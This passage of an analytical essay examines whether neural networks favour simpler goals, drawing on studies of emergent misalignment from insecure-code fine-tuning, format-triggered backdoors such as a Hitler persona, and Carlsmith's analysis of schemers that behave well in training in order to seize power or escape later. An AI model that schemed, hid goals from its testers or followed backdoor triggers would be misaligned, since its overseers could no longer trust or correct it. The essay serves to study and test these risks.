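These figures combine simplicity with salience and assume that training gives full weight to each bit of fit. Each model also saw the examples five times, which could change the weight of a counterexample. Still, the table gives an idea of how much pretraining might matter, since the surface rule's advantage shrank from several hundred bits to almost nothing on the same fine-tuning tasks.

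The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Warstadt and colleagues used smaller networks for the smaller pretraining sets, and the public RoBERTa had also been pretrained on other kinds of text. They classified the features as surface or grammatical in advance but didn't measure how complex each one was. The "surface" label also didn't always predict what models would learn. Most models ignored sentence length in favour of grammar, even without counterexamples, but relied heavily on whether a sentence was in title case.

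### Changing the evidence in pretraining

A more direct test changes the content of the pretraining text and keeps the later training fixed. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) did this with subject-verb agreement. In "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", the verb agrees with its subject, "dogs". A network that made verbs agree with the nearest noun, "donkey", would predict "plays".

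The researchers trained small language models from scratch on text in one language, then on English text from which they had removed sentences that could distinguish the two rules. The first text was also ambiguous for half the models, while for the rest, half of it favoured the hierarchical rule. Both groups received the same amount of text. The researchers then measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical version of an English sentence than to the ungrammatical one, using three training runs per condition.

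When the first-stage text was also English, the informative sentences raised accuracy from 56.0% to 61.5% (guessing would score 50%). The gain was 1.7 percentage points for German, 1.0 for Russian and 0.5 for Japanese. Since the second stage was the same, any gains beyond chance variation between runs must have come from the extra evidence in the first stage. But on a smaller benchmark of natural sentences, only the English gain was clear.

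Yamaguchi and colleagues also gave every word in the second text a new code number, so the two stages shared no vocabulary. The gain then almost vanished, even when both texts were English and followed the same grammar. Restoring 1,000 shared tokens brought it back. A concept from pretraining may therefore shorten a later rule only if something in the new data connects to it. In the second stage, the researchers froze the layers that relate words to each other. Ordinary fine-tuning can overwrite those layers, so its results may differ. Brown and Young's small agents, which had no frozen layers, also kept preferences from a first stage of training.

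### Insecure code and broad misalignment

In those experiments, the researchers chose both candidate rules in advance. Jan Betley and colleagues came across a broader rule by accident, in work published in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned language models to answer programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave some harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praise for Nazis or dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

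Training data in which requests for code are answered with insecure code fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code when someone asks for code", and a broad one, "act maliciously". A network without pretraining has no concept of malice, so the broad rule would be very long for it. Pretraining includes text about many malicious people, so a pretrained model may need only a few bits to refer to such a character. The narrow rule also needs a condition limiting the behaviour to code. On this account, pretraining makes the broad rule shorter than the narrow one.

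*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the original study. One used the same requests but answered them with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Models trained on either dataset showed no broad misalignment in the original tests, so insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause it. Betley and colleagues suggested that when the user asks for insecure code, the answer no longer implies malicious intent.

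The controls kept either the requests or the answers the same, and the experiments measured the share of harmful answers to unrelated questions. They didn't measure the length of either rule, so the claim that "act maliciously" is simpler for a pretrained model is an inference from the models' behavior.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. This fits the description-length explanation, but the circularity objection applies if "easier" only means that training usually produces the broad rule.

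### Ninety facts or one person

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), also by Betley and colleagues, provides a clearer case for description length. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, the training data contained 90 questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer, and about 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for the answer in a distinctive format. After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 behaved normally on ordinary questions, but when a question asked for that format, it answered as Hitler and became broadly misaligned.

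A model could fit the 90 answers by memorizing them or by adopting the one identity that explains them all. If each answer were one of 16 equally likely options, listing all 90 would take 360 bits, while naming one person out of a million would take about 20. These numbers are invented, but the name would be shorter than the list under most plausible assumptions. However, the name can replace the list only if the network learned about that person in pretraining.

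The format also affects which rule the model learns. The ordinary examples contradict "always answer as Hitler", so the rule needs a condition. Adding "when the question asks for this format" makes the rule a few bits longer but lets it fit all the data.

### Rules with a condition

Dubiński and colleagues studied such conditions more systematically. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes that contained poison only if the dish was fish. They then asked the models matched pairs of questions, one ordinary and one with a maritime theme. When poisoned fish recipes made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry.

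The training data fit both "poison fish recipes" and "be malicious about anything to do with the sea". The model's behaviour fell between the two: some of its answers outside recipes were malicious, but most were harmless. These rates are shares of answers sampled from trained models, so they can't be compared directly with the share of training runs that learned a rule in the earlier experiments.

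In another experiment, the researchers trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. The conversation contradicts the rule "always act maliciously", and the models gave very few misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the test asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding tasks, the misaligned answers returned. The table shows the average rate of misaligned answers over the same questions.

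| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the Python format, the rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and below 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mix with up to 90% insecure code. With the format, reducing the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the data did little to lower GPT-4o's rate. One likely reason is that the data contain no ordinary questions in a coding format, so they remain ambiguous about how to answer such questions, however much ordinary conversation they include.

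Training on helpful conversation after the insecure code was more effective. After 10,000 such examples, GPT-4o's rate with the Python format fell to about 0.4%. The order of training may therefore matter, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of order from the effect of how much of each kind of data was used.

Dubiński and colleagues also repeated the control in which users ask for insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on this data still gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned class materials and a legitimate purpose. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to questions with the same wording. For GPT-4o trained on the teaching data, the rate with this wording was only 0.3%, so different pretrained models can generalize differently from the same examples.

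Chance also affects which rule a model learns. The researchers trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on the Hitler data with an added instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", to give the model another explanation for the odd answers. This method, called inoculation prompting, suppressed the persona in nine of the ten runs when the test left out the instruction. When the test instead included "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of these nine models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. All ten runs used the same data, so a single fine-tuned model can't show which condition pretraining favours.

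### Is the broad rule really the shorter one?

Li and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on harmful data gave more harmful answers to questions that resembled that data. They measured the distance between each question and the average training prompt in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned six models on various harmful datasets, in 12 combinations, and scored their answers to 822 questions. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. If the models had simply learned "act maliciously", their misalignment shouldn't depend much on this distance.

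This measurement comes before the outcome, as a proper test requires, but it is of how similar the questions are rather than how long the rules are. The correlation also looks stronger than it would for individual questions, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the best result. They acknowledge another complication with the three datasets, out of four, that contained advice. Open-ended questions tended to be closer to that training data, and they also leave more room for a harmful answer.

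The form of the data matters even when the content stays the same. Li and colleagues rewrote harmful advice as code and insecure code as advice. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average. A rule such as "act maliciously" is equally long in both cases, so its length alone can't explain the difference. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similar problem in experiments that try to reverse the misalignment. A few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, largely because the responses differed in length. After the researchers corrected for length, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

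The description-length account also assumes that the model has a concept of malice that it can specify with a short description, whatever the training data. Li and colleagues looked for such a concept by computing the direction in a model's internal activity that separates misaligned from aligned answers. The directions were similar for models trained on bad medical and financial advice (a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but the similarity was about zero for bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. These models apparently didn't all use one shared concept of malice, at least not one that a single direction captures.

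Li and colleagues conclude that the models don't acquire a general evil persona. To support this, they compared these models with others that were only instructed to be evil. In the instructed models, the correlation between distance and harmful answers averaged close to zero, but it ranged from −0.66 to 0.69 across the four models tested. The results could also fit a persona that the model adopts more readily in familiar contexts, much as the Hitler persona appeared only with a particular format.

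Other findings from 2026 suggest that prior knowledge plays a role, but they don't show which rule is shorter. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) measured how accurately a model performed six synthetic tasks before training it to misbehave on them. Misalignment spread further to other domains from the tasks the model had learned well, as expected if rules built from familiar concepts are easier to extend. But the paper tested only six tasks, and accuracy on a task doesn't measure the description length of a rule. Dubiński and colleagues also report that conditional misalignment increased with the negative log-likelihood of the training answers, which is the number of bits a model needs to encode them. This measures the code length of the data rather than of the rule, and a narrow rule and a broad rule can fit the same data equally well.

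## What would such results show about the goals of frontier AI systems?

If someone ran the missing experiment and found that small agents strongly favour the shorter of two goals that earn the same reward, this would support the claim that small networks favour goals with short descriptions. We would need a further argument to conclude that the goals of the most capable AI systems follow the same preference. Shah doubted in 2019 that it was worth knowing which wrong goals an agent learns. Whether it is worth knowing depends heavily on how much carries over from small networks to frontier systems.

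The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a toy agent, the one that ignored the coin, to illustrate how a general-purpose model might draw the wrong lesson from its training data. One example is enough to show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but predicting which goal a frontier system will learn requires a pattern that holds in both toy agents and frontier systems.

### How far each outcome should move the two claims

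The experiment has four main possible outcomes. The odds in favour of the shorter goal could rise steeply with the complexity gap, stay flat, or rise in some architectures but not others. Or agents could mostly pursue whichever goal involves the more salient feature, regardless of the goal's length.

In an invented example, an observer gives the toy claim a 50% chance of being true. They give the frontier claim a 30% chance if the toy claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false, or 20% overall. They also decide in advance how likely each experimental outcome would be if the toy claim is true and if it is false.

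| Outcome | Chance if toy claim is true | Chance if it is false | Toy claim afterwards | Frontier claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 60% | 10% | 86% | 27% |
| Flat | 5% | 25% | 17% | 13% |
| Depends on architecture | 20% | 35% | 36% | 17% |
| Driven by salience | 15% | 30% | 33% | 17% |

For the steep outcome, Bayes' rule gives the toy claim a probability of

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.86,$$

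and the frontier claim a probability of $0.86 \times 0.3 + 0.14 \times 0.1 \approx 0.27$.

So a result that raises the probability of the toy claim by 36 percentage points raises that of the frontier claim by only 7. Even certainty about the toy claim would leave the frontier claim at 30%, because the observer doubts that the toy result extrapolates to frontier systems. If the observer had good reason to replace that 30% with 60%, the same result would take the frontier claim from 35% to 53%. Once the toy result is reasonably clear, evidence about whether results from small systems carry over to large ones is therefore more useful than further runs of the toy experiment.

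The table's architecture row probably overstates the support for the frontier claim. If the preference varies between a small Transformer and a small convolutional network, small networks of any kind become a worse guide to large ones. Lowering the 30% to 20% for that reason would give about 14%, roughly what a flat result would have given.

If salience drives the preference, someone studying a frontier system would need to find out which possible goals its training makes salient. Carlsmith points out that the goal the designers specified and the reward itself are both especially salient during training, so a preference for salient goals wouldn't necessarily favour a goal unrelated to either.

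### How much is a simpler goal worth?

The claim about frontier systems matters most for scheming. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith examines whether training would produce a schemer, a model that earns high reward to gain power later, in service of a goal that extends beyond the episode (the period whose results training rewards). He compares schemers with models that pursue the specified goal, a proxy for it, or reward itself within the episode.

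Simplicity might favour schemers because a very wide range of long-term goals could motivate scheming. A model that isn't scheming needs a goal that leads directly to high reward, and most goals don't. Some of the goals that motivate scheming may therefore be simpler than any goal a non-schemer could have.

Carlsmith thinks schemers probably have this advantage, but that it is "quite small". Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most about a million parameters, so a goal that doesn't involve honesty would save at most a millionth of the network.

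Even that overstates the saving, because a schemer has to understand what its trainers want in order to provide it, so the concept of honesty will be somewhere in the network anyway. Carlsmith therefore considers the possibility that the goal is just a pointer to a concept the model already has. If there are $2^{50}$ concepts to choose from, an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average to pick one out. At one parameter per bit, the simplest schemer's goal would save at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network.

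Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how simplicity affects training. In the mechanism Carlsmith finds most compelling, a simpler goal frees parameters that the network can use to earn more reward. The advantage would then depend on the share of the network freed, and 50 bits is a negligible share, about a twenty-billionth. But if each extra bit halves a goal's prior probability, the size of the network doesn't matter, and 50 bits correspond to odds of about $10^{15}$ to 1 in favor of the simpler goal. If it takes three extra bits to halve the probability, a slope of one third, the odds are about 100,000 to 1. The slope would have to be about 0.02 for the odds to fall to 2 to 1. Carlsmith does not assume that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity, so his conclusion rests partly on the slope, which a toy experiment could measure.

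Scheming, on the other hand, requires extra reasoning. A schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal, and it has to keep checking whether it is time to escape or seize power. Carlsmith expects the checking to be harder, especially if people monitor the model closely and set traps for it. A schemer may also sabotage its work before it escapes, which takes more reasoning and usually reduces its reward.

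Carlsmith compares the extra reasoning with the parameters saved by a simpler goal, for a model that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to behave well takes ten steps, it uses at least 0.1% of the sequence, whereas the simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. He guesses that the extra steps matter more than the saved parameters. The calculation is very rough, as he says. A model with some form of memory might not need to repeat the decision, and the reasoning might run in parallel with useful work. The calculation also compares shares of capacity, which makes sense only if simplicity matters through its effect on reward. Carlsmith adds that both differences could easily be too small to matter compared with the noise from other factors, such as how early the developer stops training.

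If training selects very strongly for simple goals, regardless of the route it takes, it could produce schemers whose goals have nothing to do with their training tasks. For example, if the simplest long-term goal for a model with a detailed understanding of the world were "maximize hydrogen", training should tend to produce schemers with that goal, even if every training task was about gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this, and notes that most stories about schemers give them goals with some connection to their training. Anyone who predicts scheming from a toy experiment that finds a strong simplicity bias should either accept the hydrogen prediction or explain why training would favour a more familiar goal.

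Strong selection for simplicity also undermines one reason for scheming, which is that a model can protect its goal by behaving well. If further training will replace the goal with a simpler one however the model behaves, behaving well won't protect it. Hubinger suggested to Carlsmith that a model might behave well anyway, in case it is the kind of model that training favours. Carlsmith replied that a model has no reason to think it is that kind if it can tell that its goal isn't the simplest. Strong selection for simplicity with little path dependence would therefore make simple goals more likely and remove some of the motive to scheme.

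### The dispute over counting arguments

Carlsmith puts more weight on a counting argument than on simplicity. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so without other information the possibility deserves to be taken seriously. In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize.

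Their example is a network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the wrong ways of answering the unseen problems vastly outnumber the right one, yet such networks learn to add. Bad solutions do exist, often near good ones. In another experiment they cite, researchers rewarded networks for failing on held-out data. Those networks had near-perfect accuracy on the training set but scored below 53% on the test set, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on the test set. The number of bad solutions is therefore weak evidence of how often training finds one.

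Belrose and Pope extend the objection to simplicity. If "simple" means "short in an efficient code", simplicity is just another word for probability, which is a version of the circularity objection. They also offer a parody argument that training should favour memorization, because a network that memorizes its training data can give the same answer to every other input, which is simple. This parody is weaker than the one about counting, because such a network would have to store every training example as well as the constant answer. For a large training set, that takes a much longer description than a procedure for addition.

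In comments on their essay, Hubinger and others argued that the count should be over the programs or parameter settings that training might produce, with simpler functions having more of them. Counting this way predicts that networks generalize. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes added that counting and simplicity then describe the same thing. A program that leaves its goal unspecified is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, and whatever bits happen to fill the unspecified part become the goal.

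One critic in that discussion asked what counting goals adds once every goal has a weight, and pointed to CoinRun. Moving the coin in only 2% of training levels was enough to make most agents go for the coin, even though astronomically many strange rules would also fit that training data. Byrnes replied that any goal fits the training data if the model is scheming, and that CoinRun agents can't scheme. He agreed that counting provides negligible evidence if there are other reasons to rule out scheming.

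The probability a counting argument gives also depends on what one counts. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one randomly chooses the chord's endpoints, its distance from the centre along a radius, or its midpoint. Similarly, the same kind of goal could be rare or common depending on whether one counts programs, network weights or English sentences. The post accepts that counting arguments provide some evidence, but less of it the further the count is from how developers train AI systems.

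Toy experiments can help here because they measure how often training produces each goal, so nobody has to assume a way of counting the possible goals. If an experimenter trains 100 agents on data that fit several goals, the fraction that learn each goal indicates how likely training is to produce it. The result holds only for those agents and that training method.

### Results that should change someone's mind

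The argument that training will produce schemers because their goals can be simple would be weaker if description length had no effect on which goal the networks learned, or if salience outweighed large differences in length. Its defenders would then need to show that description length matters in large systems although it doesn't in small ones.

The counting argument is easy to test by giving an agent one intended goal and nine rivals, all equally long, equally salient and equally rewarded in training. If the number of rivals matters, about 90% of runs should learn one of the nine. If half the runs still learn the intended goal, the extra rivals had much less effect than the argument predicts. Shah and colleagues' networks relied on one simple feature and ignored 249 complex ones. This is evidence against a version of the argument that weights all rules equally, but it doesn't refute one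 that gives simple rules more weight.

Carlsmith's argument would be most challenged by a slope that doesn't shrink as networks grow. If a gap of 4 bits matters as much in a network with a billion parameters as in one with a million, then the effect of simplicity doesn't depend on the share of parameters it saves, and his estimate of 50 bits would no longer be reassuring.

Belrose and Pope think the evidence about inductive biases points against scheming, partly because networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. A schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. Networks' difficulty with parity supports the claim that they have this preference, but a schemer's rule may be much less sensitive than parity. For example, a schemer might behave well unless six separate signs of an opportunity are all present.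 If every combination of signs is equally common, this rule is very simple by the measure of average sensitivity, scoring $6/2^5$, or about 0.19, compared with 1 for a rule that depends on a single attribute and 6 for the parity of six.

An experimenter could test this with two rules that agree in training. One switches its answer when a rare combination of cues appears, while the other changes gradually and takes more bits to describe. If networks regularly learned the switching rule, that would count against Belrose and Pope's view. The training data would have to exclude the rare combination, since networks can learn a switch from examples of it, as the fine-tuned models with format-dependent misalignment did.

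They would also have reason to reconsider if small networks trained on ambiguous data usually learned an unintended goal, even when the intended one was just as short and salient. They write that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalize the way humans want. The addition example supports this claim only for test problems much like the training problems, but tests that distinguish between goals deliberately use cases unlike the training data.

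### Obstacles to extrapolation

Even a steep slope in every small network might not show which goals are short for a frontier model. The illustrative agent's goals consist of attributes such as stripes, whereas a language model's goals can refer to concepts it learned in pretraining. Carlsmith imagines a database in which "pleasure" is entry 15 and "wabi-sabi", a Japanese aesthetic of imperfection, is entry 125,355. Writing those numbers takes 4 and 17 bits, but the difference would come from the order of the entries, and it isn't clear why more complex concepts should come later. The best reply is that researchers can measure lengths in the model's own terms, as Lovering and colleagues did when they used code lengths to predict which features BERT would rely on. This makes the extrapolation more plausible, but the circularity objection then applies.

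Toy agents may also be unable to learn the rival goals that matter most. An agent can't seek its grader's approval, or scheme by behaving well to protect some other goal, unless it has some understanding of its own training. In a maze, a goal is a candidate only if pursuing it leads the agent to the reward. Once a model can scheme, goals unrelated to the training tasks also become candidates, so the small experiment leaves out most of the possible goals.

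Such results would give only part of the answer, and how much they show depends on when the unwanted goal arises. In one common story, a model first acquires an ambitious proxy goal and only later understands that it is in training. Carlsmith notes that researchers can study the early stage in models that don't yet have that understanding. Toy experiments on which proxy goal a network learns would bear on that stage, but they would have little bearing on a story in which training creates the goal only after the model is able to scheme.

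Another objection is that developers train on so much varied data that two goals will rarely fit it equally well, and small differences in fit add up. If a rival goal fits each example a millionth of a bit worse, the difference over a billion examples is 1,000 bits. That is 20 times the largest simplicity advantage in Carlsmith's estimate based on pointers, assuming that training gives full weight to each bit of fit. So for most pairs of goals, simplicity may have little effect on which one a system learns.

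But a careful schemer gives the same answers in training as a model with the intended goal, so no amount of ordinary data will distinguish them. Approval-seeking is similar, but more data can even strengthen it if graders make predictable mistakes. The objection therefore applies least to the goals that cause the most concern. It still partly applies to scheming, because a schemer that puts effort into its plans or sabotages its work may lose reward, in which case the two goals no longer fit the training data equally well.

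Behaviour is a better guide to the goals of small agents than to those of frontier models. A maze agent can't tell that it is being tested, but a capable model might, and could behave well for that reason. According to Carlsmith, the test people most want to run would give the model a real chance to seize power, but they can't run it safely. The substitutes are traps, which mislead the model about its situation, and honest tests, which give it a real but secure opportunity to pursue whatever it wants.

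Belrose and Pope would question the idea of a hidden goal, because they regard goals as a way of summarizing behaviour. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes surgical plans and a classifier picks the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The system has an explicit objective, but they expect that optimizing harder for it would produce plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room, rather than clever schemes to avoid lawsuits. If they are right, experiments can fully measure a network's goals by recording its choices. But a summary of behaviour is reliable only for the situations it covers, and a frontier model's most important choices may come in situations nobody has tested.

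Frontier systems also go through more training stages than the networks in these experiments. Developers pretrain and fine-tune a model, train it on human feedback, and then reward it for verifiably correct answers. Brown and Young point out that developers explicitly design some of these stages to shape a model's values. A single-stage experiment with random starting weights leaves out all of this. The best reply to this objection is that Brown and Young could predict much of their agents' behaviour from the sequence of goals in training. However, their two stages were the same kind of task with different objects. It is unknown whether a similar method could predict the combined effect of training on internet text and then on programming problems.

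Scale may strengthen or weaken the bias itself, and there are plausible arguments for both. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, the fitted penalty on complexity fell as networks became wider, which suggests a weaker effect in frontier systems. But a larger network can implement procedures that are short to describe and take many steps to run, so it may be able to find simple solutions that a small network can't implement. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalize better, which is consistent with a stronger preference for simple functions but doesn't establish one for simple goals. Researchers can at least investigate this obstacle directly.

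### Experiments that would narrow the gap

The most useful extension would be to repeat the experiment at several model sizes with the same objects, rewards and complexity gap. This table shows how many of 100 runs should learn the longer of two goals if the gap is 4 bits and the smallest network has a slope of 1.

| Parameters | Slope stays at 1 | Slope halves each time | Slope falls tenfold each time |
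|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 million | 6 | 20 | 43 |
| 100 million | 6 | 33 | 49 |
| 1 billion | 6 | 41 | 50 |

The last column shows the results expected if the effect depended on the share of the network's parameters that a shorter goal saves. In that case, increasing the network's size from 1 million to 10 million parameters would nearly eliminate the preference. With a hundred runs per size, researchers could easily distinguish that pattern from a constant slope.

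Pretraining a hundred models with a billion parameters each would be expensive. Fine-tuning a hundred copies of one pretrained model would cost far less, but every copy would start with the same concepts and habits. The results would therefore show the effect of chance in fine-tuning but not its effect in pretraining. A compromise is to pretrain a handful of models at each size and fine-tune perhaps twenty copies of each.

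Researchers on different sides could also publish their predictions before anyone trains a network. Suppose one group predicts that 6% of runs will learn the longer goal, another predicts 30%, and 25 of 100 runs do. The result is then

$$\left(\frac{0.30}{0.06}\right)^{25}\left(\frac{0.70}{0.94}\right)^{75} \approx 7 \times 10^7$$

times as probable under the second prediction. Few disputes in this field come close to evidence of that strength. In practice each group would spread its probability over a range of percentages, which would give a smaller ratio. The registration should also fix the description language, the controls for salience, and what each group would conclude from each outcome.

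Registered predictions can also test the extrapolation. A group could estimate the slope from models of up to 100 million parameters, publish a forecast for a model ten times as large, and only then run the larger experiment. Several successful forecasts would give the observer in the Bayesian example a reason to raise the 30% link between the toy claim and the frontier claim. If the forecasts failed at ten times the size, there would be little reason to trust them for systems several orders of magnitude larger still.

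Examining a network's internal activity could show whether a goal exists there as something separate from the behaviour. An experimenter would first train agents on unambiguous data, so that their goals are known, and use them to develop a method for reading a goal from internal activity. They would then apply the method to agents trained on ambiguous data and record its predictions before running the test that distinguishes the goals. The experimenter should also change the goal's representation and see whether the agent heads for the other object while still finding its way through the maze. This step is needed because a network can represent a rule that doesn't control its output, as the competing subnetworks in Ahuja and colleagues' Transformers did.

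If changes to the network could reliably redirect the agent without damaging its navigation, that would count against the view that goals only summarize behaviour. It would also support the assumption that competing models differ only in the contents of a "goal slot", which Hubinger makes in his analysis of simplicity and Carlsmith adopts for the sake of argument. If every change that redirected the agent also damaged its navigation, the assumption would look doubtful, and there would be no clear way to compare the lengths of two goals separately from the skills needed to pursue them.

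Other experiments could add the features that maze agents lack, one at a time. Carlsmith suggests training models on episodes of different lengths and testing whether they would give up some gold coins now for more coins after the episode ends. This could also test whether models learn the simpler goal, because "collect coins" is shorter than "collect coins until the episode ends", and both earn the same reward in training if nothing after the episode counts. A model that learned the shorter goal would have acquired a long-term goal without anyone rewarding it for one.

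To study goals that involve the training process, researchers could let a language model read a description of its grader, then reward it on tasks where doing the work and satisfying the grader always coincide. They would then test it on tasks where the grader has a known flaw. By varying how many conditions the task has or how complicated the grader's rules are, they could change which goal is shorter and see whether the model's choice changes too. They would also need a control in which the model reads about a different grader, to check that it is using the description.
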